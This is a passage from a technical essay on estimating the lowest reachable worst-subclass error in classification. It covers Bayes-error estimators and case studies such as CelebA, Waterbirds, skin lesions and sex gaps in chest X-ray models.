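Suppose a team tries ten training methods and the best has a worst-subclass error of 30%. Apart from sampling error, this shows that the floor is at most 30%. The floor may be much lower, because the team has tried only ten members of $F$. In the CelebA experiment described earlier, balancing the data used to train the last layer cut the worst-subclass error by about two-thirds with the same features.

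Dai and colleagues trained logistic regression and a coding agent on the company-default task and a peer-review task, using 50 examples at each of three levels of inherent uncertainty. In both tasks, these methods fell furthest short of the best possible accuracy at the level with the lowest Bayes error. Treating their errors as the limit would therefore have been most inaccurate for the easiest versions of the tasks.

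A complete search is different. If $F$ contains only single cuts on one reading, a computer can try them all and find the one with the lowest worst-subclass error on a sample. With $N$ classifiers, $C$ subclasses and $n$ cases from each, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every measured error rate is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2NC/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one. The best value on the sample is then equally close to $H(F)$, both from above and from below. For 1,000 cuts, three subclasses and 95% confidence, the margin is 7.6 points with 1,000 cases per subclass and 2.4 points with 10,000. Nobody can search a neural network's weights this way, so for such models the lower end has to come from an estimate of a Bayes error.

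### Nearest neighbors

The oldest widely used estimate comes from Cover and Hart's 1967 analysis of the nearest-neighbor rule, which gives each new case the label of the most similar known case. Consider an input whose less likely label has probability $r$. With enough data, the nearest known case is almost identical, so its label is like a second independent draw with the same probabilities. The rule is wrong when the two draws differ, which happens with probability $2r(1-r)$. Lecture notes by Davenport and Romberg (2017) derive from this that the rule's error is at most twice the Bayes error in the limit. Averaging over all inputs gives the slightly stronger

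$$R^* \le R_{NN} \le 2R^*(1-R^*),$$

where $R^*$ is the Bayes error and $R_{NN}$ is the rule's error with unlimited data. Cover and Hart needed conditions on the distribution, and Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, gave proofs that do without them. Solving for $R^*$ turns the rule's error into a bracket:

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2R_{NN}}}{2} \le R^* \le R_{NN}.$$

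If the nearest-neighbor rule is wrong 18% of the time, the Bayes error is between 10% and 18%. For $k$ above 2, dividing the error of a vote among $k$ neighbors by $1+\sqrt{1/k}$ gives a tighter lower bound. With five neighbors and the same 18% error, that bound is 12.4%.

All of this assumes unlimited data. In a real sample, the nearest case may be quite different, which usually raises the rule's error above its limit and raises the supposed lower bound too. Dai and colleagues found that the whole bracket often lay above the true Bayes error, even with 4,000 cases, especially at the lowest level of uncertainty, where the true values were 2.6% for company defaults and 3.4% for peer review. Removing the irrelevant fields from the memos lowered the estimates at that level but did not fix them. Overestimating is the worst way to err when estimating the floor, because it makes a subclass whose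 error training could reduce look inherently hard.

*Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* compared estimates based on nearest neighbors, density, and a minimum spanning tree (a network of short links that connects all the cases). The nearest-neighbor estimates were usually the most accurate. Even so, keeping 95% of the errors within a range of five percentage points took at least 1,000 cases per class, and 2,500 with only four features. In one scenario with 20 features and 1,000 cases per class, the "lower bound" ranged from 9.6 points below the true Bayes error to 5.0 points above it. The ideal classifier's measured error on the same number of cases was within about two points of the true value, so most of the spread came from the method rather than from sampling chance.

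### Distances between classes

Other methods measure how far apart the classes are. The Bhattacharyya coefficient of two densities $p$ and $q$ is $\rho = \int \sqrt{p(x)\,q(x)}\,dx$, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. For two equally common classes,

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}{2} \le R^* \le \frac{\rho}{2}.$$

In the red and blue example with means 2 apart, $\rho$ is 0.61, so the Bayes error is between 10.2% and 30.3%. The true value is 15.9%.

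These inequalities hold exactly at any sample size, but only for the true $\rho$. In practice, people usually estimate $\rho$ by fitting a simple distribution, such as a normal, to each class. If that distribution is wrong, the Bayes error can fall outside the bracket, and more data won't fix this.

### Repeated and soft labels

A newer approach ignores the inputs. Suppose that for each of $n$ cases someone knows $\eta_i$, the probability that the correct label is 1. Statisticians call this a soft label. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) estimates the Bayes error by averaging the smaller of the two label probabilities:

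$$\widehat{R} = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \min\{\eta_i,\ 1-\eta_i\}.$$

With exact soft labels for 10,000 cases, the estimate is within 0.7 points of the truth with 95% confidence. The number of features makes no difference, because the formula does not use them.

Exact soft labels are rare, but several people can label each case, and the share who choose label 1 can stand in for $\eta_i$. This makes the estimate too low on average. If two people label a true toss-up, they agree half of the time and the case counts as certain, so its average contribution is 25% instead of 50%. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this bias shrinks in proportion to $1/m$ for $m$ labels per case, except near toss-ups, where the guaranteed rate is only $1/\sqrt m$. For 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles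 with about 50 labels each, its bound limits the bias to 0.28 percentage points, compared with 55.7 under an earlier bound. An estimate that is too low is still a valid lower bound.

The bigger problem is that people's doubts may not match the real uncertainty. On those photographs, the estimate was higher than the 0.05% test error of an existing network, so it could not have been the Bayes error for the original labels. Ushio and colleagues attribute this to a difference in how people labeled the images. The original collectors had effectively chosen labels before the photographs were shrunk, whereas the later annotators saw only the blurry small versions. Similarly, dermatologists may disagree about a photograph that contains enough information for a better classifier, or agree on an answer that a biopsy would contradict.

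Ushio and colleagues correct distorted soft labels by using one ordinary label per case. Their preferred method, isotonic calibration, sorts the cases by soft label and replaces the soft labels with the non-decreasing sequence that best fits the ordinary labels. The resulting estimate converges to the Bayes error if the original soft labels rank the cases correctly. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. If the classes are equally common and perfectly separable, a soft label of 50% for every case is perfectly calibrated but gives an estimate of 50%, when the true Bayes error is zero.

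A test called FeeBee adds label noise to real data and checks whether the estimated Bayes error rises as it should. For example, flipping 10% of labels at random raises a Bayes error of 5% to $0.10 + 0.80 \times 0.05 = 14\%$. When calibration methods were compared with this test, isotonic calibration and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, were among the best on most datasets.

To use human labels for the floor, one has to adjust them for the weights. Let $s_c(x)$ be the probability that a case with input $x$ belongs to subclass $c$ in the original population. For two superclasses, the Bayes error under weights $w$ is then an average over that population:

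$$B(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left\{\sum_{c \text{ in } 0} \frac{w_c}{\pi_c}\, s_c(x),\ \sum_{c \text{ in } 1} \frac{w_c}{\pi_c}\, s_c(x)\right\}\right].$$

People would therefore have to judge the subclass, such as the breed, not only whether the animal is a cat or a dog. The formula also magnifies their mistakes about rare subclasses. If a subclass makes up 1% of the population and has a weight of 50%, its factor $w_c/\pi_c$ is 50, so overestimating the probability that a case belongs to it by one percentage point can add as much as 50 points to the term for that case.

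### Why no estimator works for every distribution

Any estimator of the Bayes error, not just these, can be far off when the sample contains no repeated inputs. Suppose there are a billion equally likely inputs. In one world, every label is a fresh coin toss, even when an input repeats, so the Bayes error is 50%. In another, a single coin toss fixes each input's label permanently, so the Bayes error is zero. A sample of 1,000 cases almost never contains the same input twice (the chance is about 0.05%), and without repeats, samples from the two worlds are statistically indistinguishable. Whatever number an estimator gives, it is off by at least 25 points in one of them. If the two labels are the only subclasses, the floor is also 50% in the first world and essentially zero in the second, so it is just as hard to estimate.

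More data settles this case, and some estimators converge to the Bayes error for every distribution. But convergence can be extremely slow, and no estimator has a rate guaranteed for all distributions. Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999), in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*, proved that for any sequence of estimators and any sequence of positive numbers $a_n$ that shrinks to zero, there is a distribution for which the expected error of the estimate is at least $a_n$ for infinitely many sample sizes $n$.

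A guarantee therefore needs an assumption about the distribution. *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error* (Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues, 2003) studies the corresponding problem for predicting a number, assuming that the average outcome can change only at a limited rate as the inputs change. With $d \geq 5$ features, the expected error of a nearest-neighbor estimate of the floor from $n$ examples is then at most of order $n^{-2/d}$. Halving this bound takes 32 times as much data with 10 features and about $10^{15}$ times as much with 100.

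One way around this is to compress each image into a few features first. But compression can discard information, so the Bayes error on the features may be higher than on the images. A lower bound from the features is therefore guaranteed only for classifiers that use them, and a network that learns other features may have an error below it.

The upper end of the bracket deserves more trust than the lower end, because estimating it requires only fresh test data, while the lower end always depends on an assumption that the data may be unable to check.

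### The Adult income data

Chen and colleagues tried several estimators on the Adult dataset, in which the task is to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They estimated the Bayes error for men and women separately:

| Method | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 10–19% | 4–7% |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.1–4.0% | 0.1–2.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance (upper bound only) | 29% | 13% |

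For men, the nearest-neighbor interval starts at 10% and the Bhattacharyya interval ends at 4.0%. The intervals don't overlap, so at least one is wrong. The same is true for women.

It is hard to tell which one. Chen and colleagues' random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, was wrong on about 19% of men and 7% of women, as calculated from its reported error rates and the share of high earners in each group. Those errors are consistent with both methods, since the Bayes error could be anywhere below them. Nearest-neighbor bounds tend to be too high in limited samples, and this dataset has 105 features. But most of those features are yes-or-no answers, which a Bhattacharyya estimate that assumed normal distributions would fit badly.

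The choice of method affects how we interpret the gap between men and women. Chen and colleagues note that the nearest-neighbor intervals for the two groups don't overlap, and take this as a sign that noise may contribute substantially to the gap. If those intervals are right, no classifier can get below 10% error on men with these inputs, and women's incomes are inherently easier to predict. The Bhattacharyya intervals overlap, so the two Bayes errors could be equal. All the methods give higher estimates for men than for women, which is weak evidence that men's Bayes error is higher.

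They also measured how the gaps changed with more data. A false negative here is a high earner whom the model places below $50,000, and a false positive is the reverse. The gap in false-negative rates between men and women fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. To extrapolate further, they fitted each group's error rates with a curve of the form

$$\text{error} = \alpha\, n^{-\beta} + \delta,$$

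where $\delta$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The fitted limits were about 4 points for the false-negative gap and 8 points for the false-positive gap. The forest trained on 80% of the data had gaps of about 6 and 8 points, so more data of the same kind might close a third of the first gap and almost none of the second.

These limits are not floors. They describe what one training method tends toward at one cutoff, including any weakness of the model class, and a method that aimed at the worst subclass could end up somewhere else. Chen and colleagues also warn that $\delta$ is hard to estimate, because the shrinking part of the curve dominates at practical sample sizes. Two made-up curves show how hard. Both start at 30% error with 1,000 cases and reach 25% with 10,000:

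| Training cases | Curve with $\delta = 0$ | Curve with $\delta = 20\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3,162 | 27.4% | 27.1% |
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 20% |

Over the measured range the curves never differ by more than about 0.3 points, which most experiments could not detect.

### Small subclasses

If income and sex together define four subclasses in the Adult data, the forest's worst was women who earn more than $50,000, with an error of 44.8%. A fifth of the 32,561 records served as the test set. About a third of the people are women, and about a tenth of the women are high earners, which leaves roughly 215 test cases. The usual 95% interval is

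$$0.448 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.448 \times 0.552}{215}} = 0.448 \pm 0.066,$$

close to the margin of 0.064 that Chen and colleagues report. Narrowing it to one point either way would take about 9,500 such women in the test set, or 44 times as many.

Only the upper side of the interval matters for an upper limit on the floor, so one can calculate a one-sided 95% limit for each subclass and take the highest. This needs no correction for the number of subclasses, because the result is too low only if the limit for the truly worst subclass is too low. Here the limit is about 50%, so this test set can't show that the forest does better than a coin toss on its worst subclass.

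This gets worse as the subclass gets smaller. The hip-fracture model described earlier missed roughly four of 38 subtle fractures, which is compatible with a true miss rate from about 4% to 24%.

Noise also biases the measured maximum upward. Suppose a model has a true error of 20% on each of ten subclasses, and the test set has 50 cases from each. The highest measured rate will be about 29% on average, so the model seems to have a weak subclass when it has none. This makes the upper end of the bracket too loose, but still valid. Picking the best of many models on the same test set lowers the upper end and can push it below the floor, so the final measurement needs data that wasn't used to choose the model.

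The training data are also a sample. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 101 random forests on resampled versions of the COMPAS arrest records. For about half the people in the test set, two randomly chosen forests agreed on the prediction less than 70% of the time. In an older version of the Adult data, predictions were less stable for men than for women. After taking this instability into account, the researchers found that most of the standard fairness datasets they studied were already close to fair. A gap in one trained model may therefore be an accident of its training sample, so it is poor evidence of a difference in inherent hardness. The upper end of the bracket does not have this problem, because one good model is enough to show that the floor is no higher than that model's error.

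### Wrong labels

Every method so far treats the recorded labels as correct. Ushio and colleagues give an example in which two classes never overlap, but a share $\nu < 1/2$ of the labels is flipped at random. A perfect classifier then disagrees with the recorded labels on a share $\nu$ of cases, and no classifier can do better. Nearest-neighbor methods and methods that use repeated labels from the same faulty process would both correctly estimate the Bayes error for predicting the recorded labels as $\nu$, even though the Bayes error for predicting the true labels is zero.

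If a fraction $\nu$ of labels is flipped at random, equally often in both classes, the average error is easy to correct. A classifier with true error $e$ has a measured error of $\nu + (1-2\nu)e$, so a measured 14% with 10% of labels flipped means a true error of 5%. Worst-subclass error is more sensitive to wrong labels, because a few mislabeled examples from a common class can make up much of a rare one. Suppose 10,000 patients are healthy and 100 are sick, the inputs separate them perfectly, and the record wrongly lists 1% of the healthy patients as sick. The record then shows 200 sick patients, half of them healthy, so a perfect classifier appears to miss 50% of the sick.

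The floor on these recorded labels is one third. To reach it, a classifier has to label every truly sick patient and a random third of the healthy ones as sick, which gives a measured error of one third on both recorded classes. Training with group DRO on the recorded labels would therefore push the classifier toward thousands of false alarms, even though the task's true floor is zero.

Systematic labeling mistakes can make the floor measured against the recorded labels lower than the true floor. If radiologists always record subtle fractures as normal, a model can learn to do the same and have a measured error of zero on these fractures while missing every one.

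Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, suggest collecting extra or repeated labels to reduce seemingly irreducible error. This reduces the error that comes from bad labels, but not the error that comes from real overlap between the classes. The number of labels to check can be small, because the upper end of the bracket depends mostly on the worst subclass. In the Adult example, that would mean checking the incomes of the roughly 215 women recorded as high earners, plus any high-earning women wrongly recorded as earning less than $50,000.

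## What measured gaps turned out to be

The worst-subclass error of any trained model is an upper bound on inherent hardness, so a better model can show years later that most of an earlier gap was reducible. This has happened on most of the image datasets that Sohoni and colleagues used in 2020 to test GEORGE. Gaps in medical imaging have been harder to close, and researchers disagree about why.

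### Benchmarks where most of the error was reducible

Three of the 2020 tests measured accuracy on the worst subclass. Two of them used image sets described earlier: CelebA, in which blond men are rare, and Waterbirds, in which 95% of the training birds of each type appear on the matching background. In the third, U-MNIST, the task is to tell handwritten digits below 5 from the rest, but the researchers removed 95% of the 8s. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* compared nine methods on the same datasets in 2026, taking many of the figures from earlier papers. Converted to worst-subclass errors, the results are:

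| Dataset | ERM | GEORGE | Group DRO | Lowest of the nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 59.7% | 46.3% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Waterbirds | 36.7% | 23.8% | 9.3% | 7.5% |
| U-MNIST | 6.1% | 4.3% | 3.2% | 2.9% |

Apart from sampling error, the floor cannot be higher than the value in the last column, so at least 49 of the 59.7 points on CelebA were excess. Some excess was certain even before anyone trained a better model, because the ERM model did worse on blond men than a coin toss would. Group DRO's improvement came with a modest drop in overall accuracy, from 95.7% to 92.8%.

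ExMap, a method that clusters maps of the image regions behind each prediction, had the lowest error on Waterbirds. It needs no subclass labels, yet it did better than group DRO, which had the true ones. So group DRO can miss the lowest reachable error even with perfect labels. In the same comparison, retraining the last layer on balanced data also did better than group DRO, with an error of 7.9%.

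The imbalance in U-MNIST is artificial. Deleting training images of 8s does not make an 8 look any more like a digit below 5, so it cannot raise the inherent hardness. Colored MNIST is a more extreme case. It has five classes of digits, and in training each class nearly always has its own color. The mismatched combinations have only about 13 training images each. ERM got every test image of the worst combination wrong, while group DRO reduced the error to 21.5%.

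GEORGE did much worse than group DRO on CelebA because it trained on inaccurate groups. The cluster that best matched blond men contained about 88% of them, but only about 14% of its members were blond men. When Sohoni and colleagues kept the training method but clustered the features of a stronger pretrained network, about 93% of the matching cluster were blond men, which helps explain why the worst-subclass error fell to 12.7%.

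Routine training choices also affect the size of a gap. In *Change is Hard* (2023), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models, using 20 methods on 12 datasets. Their ERM models had a worst-subclass error of 42.4% on CelebA, not 59.7%. This is likely in part because they chose when to stop training by the accuracy on the worse of the two labels. Compared with the best possible stopping point, stopping at the highest overall accuracy lowered worst-subclass accuracy on CelebA by an average of 18.6 points, while their own rule lowered it by 5.0. Sohoni and colleagues saw the same effect on Waterbirds, where using the true subclass labels to choose GEORGE's stopping point reduced its worst-subclass error from 23.8% to 16.2%.

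### The last ten points on CelebA

It is much less clear what the remaining 10.7% error on CelebA consists of. If blond men are as rare in the test set as in the training set, only about 170 of its 19,962 portraits show them. The usual 95% interval around 10.7% then runs from about 6% to 15%, so the difference between 12.7% for GEORGE with better features and 10.7% for group DRO may be due to chance.

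Wrong labels could explain most of the remainder. The test set should contain about 8,200 men who are not blond. If 0.2% of them are mislabeled as blond, that adds about 16 false cases, roughly a tenth of the men labeled blond. A classifier that judged hair color perfectly would then appear to have an error of about 10% on this subclass. Careful people could also disagree about dark blond hair, because hair color has no sharp boundary. Checking the labels of 170 photographs would take little work, and without that check the 10.7% is only an upper limit on the lowest reachable error.

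Label errors would have a different effect on Waterbirds. Each bird's label comes from its recorded species, so a mislabeled species would be mislabeled on both land and water backgrounds. This would raise the measured error on both backgrounds and could not by itself explain why ERM does much worse on one of them.

### The plateau on skin lesions

The fourth dataset from 2020, the ISIC archive of skin lesions, looks very different. About half of the benign lesions without a colored patch needed histopathology, meaning a doctor took tissue for examination under a microscope. Sohoni and colleagues measured how well each model separated the lesions in this half from the malignant ones, and the AUROC (called AUC earlier) was 0.875 for ERM, 0.876 for GEORGE and 0.875 for group DRO.

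The 2026 comparison found similar results. Eight of its nine methods scored between 0.870 and 0.880. The ninth, Just Train Twice, which retrains a model with extra weight on the examples it first got wrong, scored 0.827.

Such a plateau would be expected near a floor. A floor is also plausible here, since doctors presumably order a biopsy when a lesion's appearance does not settle the diagnosis. But the 2026 tests on ISIC all used the same kind of pretrained network, a ResNet-50, so a limit common to all of them could come from the network rather than the photographs.

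AUROC is also not an error rate, so two methods with equal AUROCs on ISIC could have very different worst-subclass errors, the quantity that the floor limits. Suppose a score has only two values, and 87.5% of malignant lesions and 12.5% of benign ones get the higher value. Its AUROC is 0.875, and using it as a classifier gives an error of 12.5% on both subclasses. Now suppose half of the malignant lesions score above every benign one, half of the benign lesions score below every malignant one, and the score cannot separate the rest. The AUROC is again 0.875, but the lowest worst-subclass error this score allows is 25%.

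Showing that the plateau is a floor would require estimating the Bayes error for these lesions under suitable weights, as in the bracketing procedure. An easier test would be to add an input, such as the patient's age or an earlier photograph of the same lesion. If the AUROC rose, the limit would be at least partly due to the original inputs.

### Are women's chest X-rays harder to read?

The most closely studied medical gap is between men and women in chest X-ray classification. Both groups contain healthy and sick people, so one can be inherently harder to classify than the other.

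In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) varied the share of women in the training data from 0% to 100%. They trained networks to detect 14 conditions in a collection of 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and repeated the experiment on 20 random splits. Models did worse on whichever sex was missing from training. When one sex made up 25% of the training data, average performance on that sex was still significantly lower than with balanced data. Models trained on balanced data did about as well on each sex as models trained on that sex alone.

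That main finding is about imbalance, but imbalance cannot explain all of the results. Petersen and colleagues pointed out that for some conditions, such as pneumothorax, models did worse on women even when trained only on women. They saw no clear case of models doing worse on men after training only on men. They suggested that the task may be intrinsically harder in women, and that one possible cause is breast tissue, which partly hides the lungs. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that breast shadows can hide a lung opacity and often make the lower lungs harder for radiologists to examine.

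Two of the four researchers who made this suggestion soon helped to test it. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, used the NIH images and a second public collection, CheXpert. Some patients have more than 100 images, so the researchers kept one per patient, choosing one that showed the disease where possible. For each condition, they trained separate models on data with 0%, 50% or 100% women, using ten random splits.

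Their evidence against the breast-tissue explanation came from three checks:

- **Comparing the collections.** In the NIH images, pneumothorax models did better on men whatever the mix of the training data. In CheXpert, they did better on women. A difference in anatomy should favor the same sex in both.
- **Cropping the images.** Removing the lower two-fifths of every image, including the breasts, slightly lowered performance for both sexes and left the gap in place.
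- **Swapping the test sets.** Large gaps appeared only when the test images came from NIH, even if the model had trained on CheXpert.

Weng and colleagues concluded that something specific to each dataset caused most of the gap, though they did not know what. Their strongest evidence is the reversal between datasets. The cropping test is weaker evidence because cropping also removes part of the lungs. Neither result rules out a small effect of breast tissue.

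### Chest drains

A year later, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, found a likely cause. They clustered the images by a pneumothorax model's features and found that the clusters on which it did best and worst differed in how many patients had a chest drain. The model gave higher probabilities of pneumothorax to images with a drain, whether or not the patient had the condition.

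Men and women had drains at different rates:

| Collection and patients | Men with a drain | Women with a drain |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, with pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, with pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, without pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

This fits the reversal that puzzled Weng and colleagues. In the NIH images, more of the men with pneumothorax have a drain, which makes them easier for the model to recognize. In CheXpert, more of the men without pneumothorax have one, so the model wrongly flags more of them.

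This alone could create a gap. Suppose that, for both sexes, the model scores a patient with the condition above one without it 95% of the time if only the first has a drain, 75% if both or neither do, and 40% if only the second does. With the CheXpert rates above, the AUROC is then 0.788 for men and 0.810 for women, even though the model gives identical images the same score.

Olesen and colleagues tested the explanation by balancing the CheXpert test set so that men and women had drains at equal rates. The difference in AUROC between the sexes was significant before balancing ($p < 0.001$) but not after ($p > 0.1$). A nonsignificant difference over ten splits does not prove equality, and non-experts supplied some of the drain labels. But the explanation accounts for the direction of the gap in both collections, while the breast-tissue explanation does not.

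They also suspect a similar cause for the gap in atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Among images without atelectasis, heart monitor cables appeared in 95% of a sample from the worst cluster and 10% of a sample from the best. They did not repeat the balancing test for these cables, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

Even a better classifier might not have closed the original gap on the original test data. A drain gives real information about the patient, and a classifier that uses it optimally may still be more accurate for one sex in a given collection. The lowest reachable error on that collection can therefore differ from the lowest reachable error in a clinic that wants to diagnose patients before treatment. Balancing the drains removes this source of difference between men and women, but it does not show how accurately any classifier could diagnose patients without a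 drain. Earlier researchers measured an AUROC of only 0.77 for those patients, and whether that is close to the best possible is unknown.

### When robust training does not help

Several large comparisons in medicine found little benefit from training for the worst group. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested distributionally robust optimization and several variants of standard training on electronic health records, and found that robust training rarely did better. They concluded that further improvement might require collecting data in ways that enlarge the effective sample or make the outcome less noisy. For chest X-rays, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that simply balancing the groups was among the most reliable remedies, but it did not remove the gaps between men and women, as Olesen and colleagues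 note.

*MEDFAIR* (2022) compared bias-reducing methods across a large set of medical imaging datasets. SWAD ranked best for the worst group, but no method was significantly better than ERM on any measure, either on data like the training data or on data from a new source. Some methods ranked above ERM on familiar data but below it on data from a new source.

These results could mean that ERM was already close to the lowest worst-subclass error the model class can reach, but the test in *MEDFAIR* is a poor way to find out. It compares the methods' average ranks across datasets. A gain of 0.1 points can count as much as a gain of 30 in such a ranking, so a method could close a large gap on one dataset without ranking significantly better overall.

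Results for individual datasets are more informative. Yang and colleagues included three collections of chest X-rays and one of clinical notes, with subclasses formed by combining the label with patient attributes or other features of the data. In the following comparison, the methods knew the labels but not the attributes:

| Dataset | Smallest subclass, share of training data | Worst-subclass error, ERM | Worst-subclass error, best other method |
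|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (X-rays) | 2.6% | 31.4% | 31.3% |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 4.2% | 19.6% | 16.0% |
| CXRMultisite (X-rays) | 0.2% | 49.9% | 38.2% |
| CheXpert (X-rays) | 0.3% | 58.3% | 24.2% |

On CheXpert, at least 34 of the 58.3 points were excess. Most of the methods that gave both labels equal weight had worst-subclass errors of 24% to 26%, so the ERM model's main fault was probably that it favored the more common label. A different cutoff might have fixed much of this. Across models, though, higher worst-subclass accuracy went with lower worst-case precision, meaning that a larger share of the positive predictions for some label were false alarms.

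On MIMIC-CXR, no method improved on ERM by more than 0.1 points, which is within the variation between runs. This result looks the most like a floor. Still, Yang and colleagues found signs that such floors can be lowered. On datasets where the main problem was rare attributes, retraining the last layer on balanced data did not help, but training the earlier layers on balanced data raised worst-subclass accuracy by about 1.1 points on average. Networks pretrained on larger and more varied image collections also had consistently better worst-subclass accuracy. A model's features can therefore limit its worst-subclass accuracy even when changing its final classifier makes no difference.

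Label errors are another possible limit. Software extracted the labels in these X-ray collections from radiologists' reports, and Weng and colleagues found signs of frequent mistakes. For example, a report of "no change from previous" could lead the software to record "no finding" for a sick patient. Even a perfect model would appear wrong on mislabeled cases.

### Training on the wrong groups

Robust training can also fail because the groups do not match the cause of the errors. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, based an experiment on the chest-drain story. In one of their four datasets, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs. They chose training images in which the presence of a pacemaker matched the diagnosis for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other. In the test images, pacemakers were unrelated to the diagnosis. The other three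 datasets had the same structure, with other attributes in place of sex and pacemakers.

They trained 306 models, using different methods and different ways of dividing the data into groups. Averaged over the four datasets and two reweighting methods, one of which was group DRO, accuracy for the groups that stand in for the sexes was:

| Groups used in training | Accuracy on the worse-off group | Gap between the groups |
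|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| The two groups that showed the gap | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Misleading attribute and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Both attributes and label | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Training on the groups that showed the gap did not reduce it. The small drop in accuracy is within the variation between runs, but across all the methods tested, such training lowered overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments. Grouping the images by pacemaker and diagnosis worked better for narrowing the gap between the sexes.

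However training weights the two sexes, the pacemaker still matches the diagnosis in 80% to 95% of the weighted images, so a model can still benefit from relying on it. Grouping by pacemaker and diagnosis lets training give matching and mismatching images equal weight, which removes the misleading pattern. Putting up to 10% of images in the wrong group did little harm. Performance declined beyond that, but even with half the images in the wrong group, average accuracy on the worse-off group was 74.1%, higher than with ERM.

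Alloula and colleagues suggest that poorly chosen groups may partly explain why so many methods fail in benchmarks. Their experiment shows that this can happen, but they put the misleading pattern into the data themselves. A gap in real data may not be caused by any such pattern, or may be caused by several at once.

The three explanations for a gap imply different test results. If the groups are wrong, equalizing the suspected factor in the test data should shrink the gap, as it did with chest drains. If the methods are weak, a better one should eventually lower the worst error, as happened on CelebA and CheXpert. If the worst error is already as low as the model class can reach, neither change should lower it, but a new and informative input could. When one family of methods fails to lower the worst error on one set of groups, any of the three explanations could still be correct.

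### Finding better groups

If the usual groups miss the cause, an algorithm may find others. Bissoto and colleagues tried this with their model for detecting enlarged hearts, and its accuracy varied much more across the algorithm's groups than across the annotated ones. But some of the largest differences are weak evidence of difficulty. The group with the lowest accuracy, 61%, consists of images that the model nearly always labels as enlarged hearts. About 61% of those hearts really are enlarged, so the group's accuracy mainly reflects how often the model's positive predictions are right.

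The measured error also depends on the cutoff. Over the whole test set, the model correctly classified only 47% of enlarged hearts but 94% of the others. Its 53% error on enlarged hearts is again worse than a coin toss, so part of it must be excess. In one group with many overweight men, the model recognized only 10% of enlarged hearts. A lower cutoff would find more of them but cause more false alarms, so the 10% does not measure inherent hardness either. The AUROC, which does not depend on a cutoff, was 0.77 for that group and 0.86 for the full test set. This is better evidence that these patients are harder for this model to classify, though they might not be for another.

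Another poorly served group contained many patients with pacemakers. Bissoto and colleagues retrained the model with group DRO, using membership in this group as the only group information. On images with pacemakers, balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two labels, rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. This suggests that some of the error was reducible, but they had pacemaker annotations for only 200 test images, so a change of about three points could easily be chance.

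### Learnability and new data

In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025), Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues tried to predict which group needs more data. Their method, AEquity, trains a small network to compress and reconstruct a sample of images from each group, then measures how quickly the reconstruction improves as the sample grows. Developers collect more images from groups that seem harder to learn.

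How hard an image is to reconstruct does not show how low the error can go. An image with a complicated background can be hard to reconstruct but easy to diagnose. Two images can also be easy to reconstruct and look identical even though only one of the patients is sick. Measuring reconstruction difficulty may still help developers decide what data to collect.

Gulamali and colleagues tested it on chest X-rays of Black and white patients. With a ResNet-50, they report that it reduced the racial gap by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis. The AUROCs behind these percentages tell a more mixed story:

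| Diagnosis | White patients, before and after | Black patients, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.69 → 0.70 | 0.64 → 0.69 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.68 → 0.70 |
| Consolidation | 0.67 → 0.63 | 0.65 → 0.61 |

For atelectasis, new data nearly closed the gap by improving results for Black patients, so the old gap was mostly excess. For consolidation, a filling of the air spaces in the lung, results got worse for both groups, although the paper counts this as a 29% reduction in bias.

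They repeated the experiment with a vision transformer, a different and larger kind of network. Before any targeted data collection, the transformer's AUROC for pneumothorax in Black patients was 0.744, compared with 0.68 for the ResNet-50, so the ResNet-50's performance had not been the best that those X-rays allowed. The gap still grew, because the AUROC for white patients rose more, from 0.73 to 0.82. Targeted data collection then hardly changed the gap, which went from 7.4 to 7.0 points, and the AUROC for Black patients fell slightly, to 0.737. Without the comparison to the ResNet-50, this lack of improvement might look like a floor.
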